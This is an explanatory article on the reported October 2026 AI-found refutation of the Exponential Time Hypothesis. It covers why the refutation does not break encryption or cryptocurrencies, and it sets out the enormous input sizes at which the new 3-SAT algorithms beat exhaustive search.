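# What the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis means for cryptography

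## The Exponential Time Hypothesis, its refutation, and what cryptography needs from hard problems

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a conjecture in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computational problems require. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, of the University of California San Diego, proposed it in 1999. They conjectured that the time needed to solve the hardest instances of 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. The conjecture is false. On 26 October 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that one of their models had found.

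Encryption and digital signatures also rest on hardness assumptions, which are unproved statements that some problem takes too long to solve. ETH was one of the best-known hardness assumptions in computer science, so people in cryptocurrency asked within days of its refutation whether their keys were still safe. The answer depends on what kind of hardness ETH described and whether a cipher relies on that kind.

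### Satisfiability and the two hypotheses

Take three variables, x, y and z, each of which can be true or false, and this formula:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or z) and (x or not y or not z)

Each bracket is a clause, and the whole formula is true when every clause contains at least one true term. Three variables allow 2³ = 8 settings, and each clause here excludes one of them. The clause "x or y or z" excludes the setting where all three are false, "not x or y or z" excludes x true with y and z false, and the last clause excludes x false with y and z true. The other five settings are solutions. A formula containing all eight possible three-term clauses on x, y and z would have no solution.

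The satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether any setting of a formula's variables satisfies it. In k-SAT each clause has at most k terms, so the example above is a 3-SAT formula. There are fast algorithms for 2-SAT, but nobody has found one for 3-SAT that stays fast as formulas grow.

With n variables there are 2^n settings, and exhaustive search tries them all. Cleverer methods have existed for decades. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, gives the example of an algorithm that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985, whose running time on 3-SAT grows as φ^n, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. That is about 2^(0.69n). On 100 variables it means roughly 8 × 10^20 steps where exhaustive search needs 1.3 × 10^30, a large saving, but the exponent is still a fixed fraction of n. Later algorithms made the fraction smaller. ETH is the conjecture that the fraction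 cannot shrink all the way to zero:

For some constant δ > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(δn).

The conjecture did not specify δ, which could have been 0.3 or a millionth. It claimed only that one positive δ holds against all algorithms at once. To refute it, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out, it is enough to show that for each positive constant, however small, some algorithm runs within the limit that constant sets. The algorithm can differ for each constant. OpenAI and Anthropic published a single algorithm whose exponent eventually drops below every fixed fraction of n, which is more than refuting the original formulation requires.

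The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is about what happens as clauses get longer. For the older algorithms the saving over exhaustive search dwindles as k increases. SETH is the conjecture that it must dwindle to nothing:

For every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

SETH implies ETH, so the refutation of ETH also refutes SETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) notes that a similar conjecture remains open for formulas with clauses of unlimited length.

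### What "subexponential" means in numbers

An algorithm runs in subexponential time, in the sense that matters for ETH, if its running time is 2^(o(n)), where o(n) stands for any quantity whose ratio to n approaches zero as n grows. One example is the square root of n, which is a tenth of n at n = 100 and a hundredth at n = 10,000. The table compares 2^(√n) with two exponential functions and one polynomial.

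| Steps | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 2 × 10^3010 |
| 2^(n/10) | 1,024 | about 10^301 |
| 2^(√n) | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 10^12 |

The functions 2^(n/10) and 2^(√n) are equal at n = 100, but at n = 10,000 the first is larger by a factor of about 10^271. When n grows a hundredfold, the exponents of 2^n and 2^(n/10) also grow a hundredfold, so both functions are exponential, whereas the exponent of 2^(√n) grows only tenfold. ETH ruled out running times like 2^(√n) for 3-SAT but allowed ones like 2^(n/10), provided its constant δ was small enough.

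The bottom row shows how much larger a subexponential running time can be than a polynomial one. At n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion steps, which a desktop computer can manage, while 2^(√n) is 2^100 steps, as many as exhaustive search takes at n = 100.

### The refutation of October 2026

OpenAI announced the ETH result alongside two others, one about the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and one in quantum field theory. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the three manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand them. The bibliography of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) dates the ETH manuscript to 17 October, with a revision on 25 October.

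The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow set out the theorem two days after the announcement, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with William Gasarch. For every fixed k there is an algorithm that takes a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses and counts the settings that satisfy it, in time

(n + m)^(O(1)) × 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

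The algorithm is deterministic, meaning that it uses no randomness, and it always returns the correct count, which is 5 for the formula with x, y and z. Anyone who knows the count also knows whether a solution exists, so the theorem covers ordinary satisfiability. It is considerably stronger than refuting ETH required, because counting can be hard even where deciding is easy. Brunner and colleagues use 2-SAT to illustrate such "easy-to-decide, hard-to-count" problems.

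The factor (n + m)^(O(1)) is a polynomial and matters little. The exponent of 2 matters more. It is n multiplied by the fraction log log n / √(log n), up to a constant hidden by the O. With that constant set to 1 and logarithms taken to base 2, the fraction is 3/4 at n = 2^64, 1/2 at n = 2^256 and 1/16 at n = 2^65,536. It tends to zero, which is all that refuting ETH requires, but far more slowly than the square root in the table. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that on any input a computer could store, OpenAI's algorithm performs an exhaustive search.

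Anthropic released a paper, *A 2^(o(n)) time algorithm for 3-SAT*, on the same day, with its model Claude as the author. Its algorithm also counts solutions for every fixed k, and Brunner and colleagues give the same bound for both companies' algorithms. Anthropic reported that its model found the algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input", according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

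Both companies also supplied proofs in Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formally written proof follows from definitions and earlier steps. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker theorem than its manuscript, with (log log n)² in the exponent where the manuscript has log log n (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). With the hidden constant again set to 1, the fraction at n = 2^65,536 is 1 instead of 1/16. The fraction still goes to zero as n grows, so the weaker bound is also subexponential and refutes ETH.

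Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about, so somebody has to read the statement. Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, read the statement in OpenAI's file within a day and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, for the weaker bound. Novaknown describes two further efforts by volunteers. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand. Carlos Toledo dealt with a mismatch between machine models. The Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers stated running times for a model closer to an ordinary computer. On 6 November he reported checks that resolve this mismatch for both proofs.

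### The letter to theorists and the proofs that followed

Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT took on the ETH manuscript. In an open letter to theoretical computer scientists, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, they explained that OpenAI had told them of a claimed refutation and that their names might appear in connection with its release. They invited colleagues to help examine it. On the website for the examination, they wrote, "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim."

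That examination has not ended. Novaknown found that by 28 November the three had published no report and set no date for one. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026 and were asking the community what form it should take.

Within days, Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon University and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs, both choosing simplicity over the best running time. Fortnow recommended starting with O'Donnell's. For every fixed ε > 0, Kintali gives a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^(εn) times a polynomial that may depend on ε, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass went further with an 18-page paper. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that their paper offers an "elementary and self-contained proof". Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT heavily but describe the main ideas as their own.

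These papers seem a better guide to the state of knowledge than the missing report. Novaknown wrote in late November that no person had yet confirmed either company's proof. Perhaps no one had checked those manuscripts line by line, but the refutation of ETH no longer depends on them, because people have since written proofs that a specialist can read in an afternoon or two. When Fortnow wrote on 28 October that "the exponential-time hypothesis is toast", he had not checked OpenAI's proof himself.

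### Why P versus NP is still open

Many people who read about the refutation mistook it for a proof that P equals NP. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning at most n^c steps on inputs of length n, for some fixed c. NP is the class of problems whose solutions, once found, an algorithm can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP because an algorithm can quickly check whether a proposed setting of the variables satisfies every clause. It is also NP-complete, meaning every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

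ETH implies P ≠ NP. If P = NP, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in n^c steps for some constant c. For any δ > 0, 2^(δn) exceeds n^c once n is large enough, so this algorithm would beat every exponential bound and ETH would be false.

Refuting ETH does not prove that P = NP. Popular AI illustrates this with 2^(√n), which is subexponential but grows faster than every polynomial. Even n^10, an impractical polynomial, is larger than 2^(√n) at n = 10,000 but smaller by n = 21,000 and from then on. An algorithm with running time 2^(√n) would refute ETH without settling P versus NP. The October algorithms are much slower than 2^(√n).

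In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt introduced a scale for the difficulty of problems, which Brunner and colleagues have revived. A problem's power index is the smallest α, in the limit, for which some algorithm runs in time 2^(L^α) on inputs of length L. Exhaustive search shows that the index of satisfiability is at most 1. An algorithm with running time 2^(√L) would lower that bound to 1/2, and a polynomial-time algorithm would lower it to 0. Stearns and Hunt conjectured that the index is exactly 1, which is known as the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because the exponent in their running time, n log log n / √(log n), eventually exceeds n to any power below 1. The best known upper bound on the index is therefore still 1. Brunner and colleagues propose the Satisfiability Hypothesis as a replacement for ETH. They also list what could be assumed if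 it failed too, and there are several intermediate possibilities between its failure and P = NP.

NP-completeness does not extend the speedup to the rest of NP either, because translating a problem into 3-SAT usually makes it bigger. If a problem with n unknowns becomes a formula with n² variables, an algorithm that saves a slowly growing factor in the exponent still has an exponent near n², far worse than the n of a direct search. Computational Complexity gives Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman Problem as examples. The best algorithms for them still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps, respectively. Bringing every problem in NP down to subexponential time would require a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, which means a power index of 0.

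The refutation also raises the question of whether people should be less confident that P ≠ NP. Shortly afterward, Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduced notes from two years earlier on why theorists believe P ≠ NP. One reason was that many people had looked for a fast algorithm for SAT and failed. Another, which the author found more compelling, was that a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Researchers' long failure to find faster algorithms was also part of the case for ETH, so it now looks like weaker evidence than it did. The second reason is unaffected, because the new algorithms do not give fast algorithms for everything in NP.

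### Hard in the worst case, hard on average

ETH was a statement about worst cases. To refute it, an algorithm had to solve every 3-SAT formula within the time limit. An algorithm that failed on even a few formulas of each size would not have refuted it. If ETH had been true, hard formulas would have existed, but they might have been extremely rare, and people might not have known how to find one.

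Cryptography needs average-case hardness, which means that the problem must be hard on inputs drawn at random in the way the system draws them. A cipher's users generate their keys at random, and an attacker should fail on practically all of them. Worst-case hardness does not guarantee this, because a problem can be hard in the worst case even if only one input in a billion is hard and the rest can be solved in a second. 3-SAT, for example, is NP-complete, but random formulas with few clauses per variable are typically easy to solve.

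Cryptography also needs a way to produce hard problems together with their solutions, because whoever sets the problem must know the answer. The standard way to express this is the one-way function. Given a random x, anyone can compute f(x) quickly, but given only f(x), no feasible algorithm finds an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved the converse, and nobody ever derived a one-way function from ETH, so a proof of ETH would not have made any cipher provably secure.

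ETH still bears on cryptography, even though worst-case hardness is not enough to make a cipher safe. An algorithm that quickly solved every formula would also solve the formulas that come from randomly chosen keys, which would be enough to break a cipher. Any search for a key can be written as a satisfiability problem, since checking a key is a computation and a computation can be written as a circuit of simple logic gates. The standard conversion from circuit to formula, which Brunner and colleagues use for a different purpose, introduces a new variable for each gate's output and a few short clauses that tie the output to the gate's inputs.

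In this direction, the size of the formula protects the cipher, because the formula has a variable for every gate as well as for every bit of the key. Suppose that a key has 128 bits and the circuit that checks it has 20,000 gates. An imaginary algorithm that solved 3-SAT on n variables in time 2^(√n) would be subexponential and far better than anything known. It would still need about 2^141 steps on the resulting formula, more than the 2^128 trials needed to try every key.

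### Asymptotic and concrete security

That example mixes two ways of measuring difficulty. Asymptotic statements describe how the computation needed to solve a problem grows as its size increases without limit. ETH was asymptotic, and so is its refutation. Concrete security is the amount of computation an attack needs at the one size people use.

An asymptotic bound on running time need not give any information about the running time at a particular input size, and vice versa. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(1000√n) steps is subexponential and, for large n, far faster than exhaustive search, which takes about 2^n steps. But 1000√n is less than n only when n exceeds 1,000,000, so exhaustive search is faster for any smaller problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) makes the same point about the October results, stating that a 2^(o(n))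 bound "says nothing about any particular input size".

The same was true of ETH before it was refuted. If it had held with δ = 1/1000, the lower bound on running time at n = 10,000 would have been 2^10, or 1,024 steps, which is no protection. Nobody could have used ETH to choose a key length.

Engineers make that decision with a different quantity, the security level, measured in bits. A scheme has 128-bit security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^128 basic operations, or 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that performed 10^18 operations a second would need around ten trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe. Each bit represents a factor of two, so an attack that took 2^120 operations would need 1/256 as many. The scheme would then have 120-bit security, and the attack would still be far out of anyone's reach.

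A scheme's security level can differ from the length of its key. The two agree for a good cipher with a 128-bit key, because nobody knows an attack substantially better than trying every key. When attackers can exploit mathematical structure in the underlying problem, designers compensate with longer keys. In both cases, the security level reflects the best attacks cryptanalysts have found against that scheme over years of trying. It can fall when someone finds a better attack, and calculating it doesn't involve ETH or any other theorem or conjecture about 3-SAT.

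## What people in the cryptocurrency world asked

Everyone who owns cryptocurrency depends on hardness assumptions. A coin belongs to whoever knows a private key, a very large secret number. The owner spends the coin by signing a transaction with that key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Anyone who could compute the private key from the public one could also sign transactions and take the coins, and no bank could reverse the transfer. The failure of a famous hardness assumption was bound to worry some owners, and the name "Exponential Time Hypothesis" made the news sound worse.

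### ETH the hypothesis and ETH the currency

The Exponential Time Hypothesis and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, are both abbreviated ETH. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999, and Ethereum started running in 2015. Theorists had no reason to avoid the abbreviation among themselves, and they kept using it after the refutation. Someone who follows coin prices could easily think that the paper by Brunner and colleagues, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, is about the end of Ethereum.

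Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, reported on the refutation on 27 October. On the same day Maldonado (2026), in *OpenAI usa su IA para tumbar la ETH y prepara su revisión*, covered it for Observatorio Blockchain, a Spanish site with separate sections for Bitcoin and Ethereum. The headline means roughly "OpenAI uses its AI to bring down ETH and prepares its review", and it doesn't explain the abbreviation, which is also the symbol for Ethereum's coin. Some details suggested that it meant the hypothesis. The site filed the story under artificial intelligence, and the headline uses the feminine "la", to agree with *hipótesis*, whereas Spanish speakers usually make the coin masculine. The summary under the headline also said OpenAI's models had refuted ETH, which makes sense for a hypothesis but not for a currency.

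The word "crypto" is also ambiguous. Cryptographers have long used it as short for cryptography, while most other people now use it for cryptocurrency. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that it would be astonishing luck if "all our current crypto protocols" survived the new AI mathematicians unscathed. He meant encryption and signatures of every kind, including those that protect bank accounts and private messages. A reader who took "crypto" to mean cryptocurrency would have thought he was predicting trouble for blockchains in particular.

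*Every call* is a comic dialogue that Aaronson posted a month after the refutation. The caller, from an invented financial newsletter, asks whether the AI companies have broken RSA, a widely used encryption system, and then asks about a proof of "VP=VPN". He means VNP, which he has confused with a virtual private network. VP and VNP are classes of algebraic problems whose relationship resembles that of P and NP. The dialogue is about later rumors, not ETH, but the caller's mistake is much like reading ETH as ether, because he recognizes some letters in a theorem's name and assumes that it concerns a product he knows.

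People worried about their keys asked whether the refutation had broken Bitcoin or Ethereum, whether it had broken encryption in general, whether P now equals NP, and whether it had weakened the theory on which cryptographers build. The first three questions have short answers, but theorists have had more to say about the fourth.

### Whether the refutation breaks Bitcoin or Ethereum

The refutation does not affect the software that runs Bitcoin and Ethereum. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, wrote on 7 November that the result "changes nothing for real world software", which includes those programs, although Alkan's own examples were chip design and logistics. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, joked that the tractability of 3-SAT comes up "multiple times a day" and admitted to having no idea what he was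 talking about, but he correctly identified the audience as theoretical computer scientists who work on optimization and algorithms.

OpenAI's algorithm would be worse than guessing for a thief who wanted someone's ether. The thief would first have to write the search for a private key as a formula, with a variable for each of the key's 256 bits and for each gate of the circuit that checks the key. Szeider found that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula a computer could store, so it would go through the settings of all those variables. Even if the circuit had only 1,000 gates, far fewer than a real one, there would be 2^1256 settings. Guessing keys directly would take at most 2^256 tries, which is already far too many to be feasible.

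### Whether it breaks encryption in general

Popular AI answered on 27 October that refuting ETH would not automatically defeat modern encryption, and that such an attack "would require additional arguments". The article has no named author, and the site mostly covers hardware and AI models that people run on their own machines, so this is not a cryptographer's verdict, but the reasoning is sound. To break a cipher using the refutation, somebody would have to show that an algorithm is fast on the particular formulas that the cipher produces, at the key size in use.

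One consequence of the refutation looks at first as if it might come closer. Fortnow, on Computational Complexity, passed on an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that extends the speedup beyond logical formulas. Take any computation that guesses something and then checks the guess, using T steps altogether on a multitape Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. An ordinary algorithm can do the same job without guessing, in time

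2^(O(T (log log T)³ / √(log T))).

Searching for a key is a computation of this kind, so the observation applies to every cipher. It still doesn't help an attacker, because the exponent depends on T, not on the length of the key. Writing down a guess at a 128-bit key takes about 128 steps, but checking it takes thousands, and all of them count toward T. The logarithms increase the exponent further. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the fraction that multiplies T is 27 at T = 2^64, so the bound is 2^(27T), which is far more work than trying every key.

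Popular AI's answer applies only to this refutation, not to everything AI might do to encryption. The Ethereum researcher Justin Drake had warned about AI and cryptography before October, for other reasons. In his dialogue, Aaronson said he knew of a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, and that it would put no deployed system in imminent danger. He had also heard rumors of more dangerous results but had no specific information about them. Three days later, in *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) described an Anthropic quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind newer encryption standards. The algorithm is separate from the refutation of ETH and apparently too slow to be practical.

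### Whether P now equals NP

Cook wrote the day after the announcement that the status of P = NP "is still unknown", since a subexponential algorithm need not run in polynomial time. Popular AI also said that the refutation does not prove P = NP.

People who worry about their keys have reason to ask, because it is often said that cryptography would end if P equaled NP. In theory that is right, because one-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP. In practice, the effect of a proof that P = NP would depend heavily on the polynomial that bounds the algorithm's running time. Take again the 128-bit key whose formula has a little over 20,000 variables. If n is the number of variables, an algorithm that took n³ steps would need about 8 trillion, and a desktop computer could find the key. An algorithm that took n^10 steps would need about 2^143, more than trying every key would take.

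After Fortnow reminded readers in a post that the October algorithms do not speed up all of NP, an anonymous commenter asked whether theorists should now define a class called "LNP" for problems that grow only linearly when translated into SAT. The algorithms would speed up any problem in that class, at least for enormous inputs, but might not help with problems outside it.

### Whether it weakens the theory behind cryptography

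Fortnow and his co-blogger William Gasarch both wrote about the damage to complexity theory but didn't discuss cryptography in those posts.

Theorists valued ETH mainly for what they could derive from it. By Alkan's account, hundreds of results assume it. One of Fortnow's examples is the problem of finding a clique, a group of k people who all know one another, among n people. The obvious method checks every group of k people, which takes about n^k steps. Theorists had proved that if ETH were true, no algorithm could reduce the exponent to something that grows more slowly than k. Since ETH is false, that theorem no longer rules out a faster algorithm, but one may still not exist. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that the failure of ETH and SETH "doesn't mean their implications are false".

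A security proof in cryptography shows that if a certain problem is hard, then nobody can break a certain scheme. The scheme loses that guarantee only if the problem turns out to be easy, and for everyday encryption the problem was never worst-case 3-SAT.

The refutation of ETH leaves open all five of the worlds that Impagliazzo, in a 1995 essay, said we might live in. The worlds differ in which kinds of problem are hard. In one of them, P = NP or something close to it holds, and almost no cryptography is possible. In two others, hard problems exist but one-way functions do not. One-way functions exist in the remaining two, and one of those also has public-key encryption. Most cryptographers believe, or at least hope, that we live in the world with public-key encryption.

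The refutation also raised a more troubling question about how far theorists can trust their sense of which problems are hard. Alkan reports that Impagliazzo called it a shock and told *Science* that most researchers had expected stricter versions of the hypothesis to fall first. Gasarch wrote on Computational Complexity that three of his favorite hardness assumptions "had a bad month". They were ETH and two conjectures about much easier problems. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and was conjectured to take essentially n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem, which is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, was conjectured to take essentially n³. Anthropic obtained algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. Gasarch added that a fourth favorite, the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard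 it is to find approximate solutions, had been proved true.

In his notes from two years earlier, Gasarch had pointed out a weakness that these three assumptions shared. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that every problem in NP translates into SAT, which supports the belief that P ≠ NP. Gasarch wished for a similar theorem to support ETH and the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths, but doubted that anyone could prove one. Without it, the main evidence for the three assumptions was that everyone who had looked for faster algorithms had failed to find them.

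By that test, the assumptions behind everyday encryption do not look very strong either. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A fast factoring algorithm would break RSA, but nobody knows how to turn one into a fast algorithm for SAT, so confidence that factoring is hard also rests largely on failed attempts to do it quickly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RSA, though. On a list of a billion numbers, the improvement from n² to n^1.9992 saves less than 2% of the work if the hidden constants are equal, whereas breaking RSA would require an enormous saving at the key sizes in use, which cryptanalysts have spent decades looking for.

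Gasarch also suggested that theorists might replace ETH with the assumption that, for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). This is much weaker than ETH, and weaker than the Satisfiability Hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues favor. He suggested it a little ruefully, having just joked that his replacement for the 3SUM conjecture would last until AI refuted that too.

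Many theoretical cryptographers already assume something at least as strong as Gasarch's replacement. Suppose that inverting some function on n-bit inputs takes 2^(√n) steps, and that the circuit computing it has n² gates. The search for an input can then be written as a 3-SAT formula with N variables, where N is about n². If Gasarch's replacement were false, some algorithm would solve 3-SAT on N variables in time 2^(N^(1/8)), which is about 2^(n^(1/4)) steps here, fewer than the 2^(√n) assumed. So anyone who believes such a function exists must also believe Gasarch's replacement. The October algorithms do not threaten the function, because their exponent on that formula is close to n², which makes them slower than trying all 2^n inputs.

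Some research schemes rely on stronger assumptions than this, such as fully exponential hardness or the hardness of problems like 3SUM. The October results do matter for those schemes.

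## The input size at which the new algorithms beat exhaustive search

Apart from those research schemes, the small size of the formulas is enough to protect cryptography from the October algorithms. OpenAI proved that its algorithm is faster than exhaustive search on all sufficiently large formulas, but its paper doesn't state how large they must be. Several people have since worked out the size from the proof.

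### Szeider's two thresholds

Szeider published the first answer on 27 October, the day after the announcement. He computed the input size at which the algorithm first does anything other than try every setting, using the parameters in OpenAI's paper and the tests that determine which branch the algorithm takes. A short Python script reproduces the result in exact integer arithmetic. He takes no position on whether the proof is correct.

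OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms, each with its own threshold. The algorithm in the main text, which has the weaker bound with (log log n)² in the exponent, does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The algorithm in Appendix D, which attains the bound of the main theorem, does the same on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) traces the second number to parameters extracted from Appendix D. The algorithm adds the number of variables to the number of clauses, takes the base-2 logarithm and rounds up. It then divides the result by 2^17 (131,072) and rounds down to get the number of levels of detail that its first step keeps. If that number is zero, the first step has nothing to work with, and the algorithm sums over all the settings directly.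 The number of levels stays at zero until the rounded logarithm reaches 131,072.

In decimal, 2^131,071 has about 39,500 digits and would fill a dozen or so printed pages. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, or about 2^266. Replacing every atom with another universe of the same size would give 10^160 atoms, and reaching 2^131,071 would take about 490 rounds of this. The threshold in the main text has about three billion digits.

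These thresholds are numbers of variables, not steps. The formula for a 128-bit key search has about one variable per gate. Published circuits for AES, the most widely used cipher, have a few tens of thousands of gates, and those for SHA-256, the hash function in Bitcoin, have somewhat over 100,000. Their formulas therefore have roughly 2^15 and 2^17 variables, compared with a threshold of 2^131,071. All the data storage in the world holds fewer than 2^100 bits, far too few for a formula as large as the threshold.

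### Why the formulas have to be so large

Dias and Lima explain the main-text algorithm with an example small enough to check by hand. The formula, in slightly different notation, is (x or y) and (y or z). It has five solutions, four with y true and one with y false and x and z both true. Because both clauses contain y, one can't count the solutions of each separately and multiply. That method works when the clauses share no variable, and on a large formula it would be far quicker than trying every setting.

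The algorithm gets around this by changing the formula gradually. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it replaces the y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number that can vary. Each clause becomes a polynomial that, at T = 0, equals 1 if the setting satisfies the clause and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the two polynomials and adding up the results over all eight settings gives 5 − 2T, which is the true count at T = 0. At T = 1 the second clause has become "z or z", so the clauses no longer share a variable and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm also computes the slope there, which is −2. A value and a slope determine a straight line, so it can follow the line back to T = 0 and get 5.

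On a large formula the line becomes a complicated curve, and the algorithm needs values and rates of change at many choices of T. At each T, the variables fall into groups that are almost independent of one another. Each extra variable in a group doubles the time to count within it, so counting is faster with many small groups. However, smaller groups leave more connections between groups to track, and the rates of change also take a lot of computation.

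When OpenAI's construction balances these costs, the number of groups grows only like √(log n) / (log log n)². With natural logarithms and no hidden constant, this expression stays above 1 only from about n = 10^2,390, and a single group would leave the variables unsplit. Alkan mentioned outside estimates that the bound OpenAI checked in Lean gives an advantage above roughly 10^2,389 variables, which looks like the same calculation. That figure is far too low for the algorithm itself. With the parameters OpenAI used, Szeider's threshold for the main-text algorithm has billions of digits instead of a few thousand.

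### When OpenAI's algorithm becomes faster

Szeider's thresholds mark the point where the algorithms stop being exhaustive searches, but the algorithms could still be slower than exhaustive search well beyond it. Dias and Lima looked for the point where OpenAI's proof first guarantees a speedup. They focused on the Appendix D algorithm and on formulas of bounded density, where the number of clauses per variable stays below a fixed limit.

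For these formulas the running time is at most 2^(Cn/√(log n)), where C is a constant that OpenAI's paper does not give. With natural logarithms, this bound is lower than the 2^n of exhaustive search only when n exceeds e^(C²), which is about 10^43 for C = 10 and about 10^174 for C = 20.

For random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, near the density where they go from mostly having solutions to mostly having none, Dias and Lima found that C is about 600,000, which puts the threshold above 2^(5 × 10^11) variables. A formula of bounded density is guaranteed a speedup only if its variables and clauses together number more than 2^(10^9). No computer could hold a formula that large. Dias and Lima mistakenly write that no computer could write down a number with a billion binary digits, which would fit in about 130 megabytes.

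Just above Szeider's threshold of 2^131,071, the algorithm no longer tries every setting, but it may well be slower than exhaustive search. Dias and Lima's formula for its guaranteed running time gives more than 2^(88n) steps there, compared with 2^n for exhaustive search. The algorithm could be faster than its guarantee, but probably not by much. On small cases, Dias and Lima counted the combinations that its first step would go through, and the exponent of the exact count was within 10 to 13% of the estimated exponent.

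Ruhollah Majdoddin made a similar calculation in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but compared the algorithm with the best known methods instead of exhaustive search. This is a harder test, because the best methods for counting solutions take at most about 2^(0.71n) steps. For formulas with one clause per variable, Majdoddin estimated that the Appendix D algorithm is faster only above 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses. Dias and Lima's constants give the same figure for these formulas, which is some evidence that both calculations are right.

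The true threshold may be even higher. One of the inequalities OpenAI states for its parameters holds only when the base-2 logarithm of the input size is at least 2^85, or about 4 × 10^25. In a note of 29 October, Tulsyan treats this inequality as a condition of the proof, but Majdoddin sets it aside.

### Anthropic's algorithm and the figure in the press

*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. The article credits this figure to "Anthropic's own analysis" but doesn't link to the analysis.

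The abstract of Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives no threshold. According to Majdoddin, Anthropic says in the paper that its bound in terms of the number of clauses, m, beats exhaustive search only when log m > 8000. This requires more than 2^8000 clauses, or about 10^2,408, which doesn't match the figure in the press.

Voss's number is closer to one of Majdoddin's. Majdoddin found that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's algorithm is faster than the best known methods only above 2^33,858 clauses (about 10^10,192). Tulsyan got the same number when comparing the version of the algorithm in Anthropic's Lean proof with exhaustive search. Voss may have used one of these figures, or a rounded version of it. But 10^10,000 is much too low for 3-SAT formulas with no limit on the number of clauses, for which Majdoddin puts the threshold at 2^(2.2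 × 10^12) variables.

The published figures differ so much partly because Anthropic's algorithm works in levels. Each extra level reduces the exponent of the running time by about 30% but roughly squares the formula size the algorithm needs. Against a somewhat faster competitor, the algorithm can need two more levels, which raises the threshold to about its fourth power, from 2^8000 to something like 2^33,000. Szeider also evaluated Anthropic's algorithm, for five clauses per variable, and found that it beats exhaustive search only above 2^275,616 clauses. Majdoddin's model reproduces that number exactly.

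### Whether later work could lower the thresholds

Theorists call algorithms that help only at enormous input sizes "galactic", a term from Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan. Researchers writing a first proof usually try to show that an algorithm exists and spend little effort on its constants, so its threshold is a poor guide to what later researchers might achieve.

Multiplication offers some precedent. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published a method for multiplying integers that saves time only on very long numbers, and software now uses it for numbers with tens of thousands of digits. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that is faster still in theory. Their proof applied only to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) binary digits, a threshold far above either of Szeider's, but they hoped refinements might make the method practical for numbers with billions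 or trillions of digits. Other galactic algorithms remain impractical. Nobody uses the theoretically fastest ways to multiply matrices, which descend from work of the 1980s.

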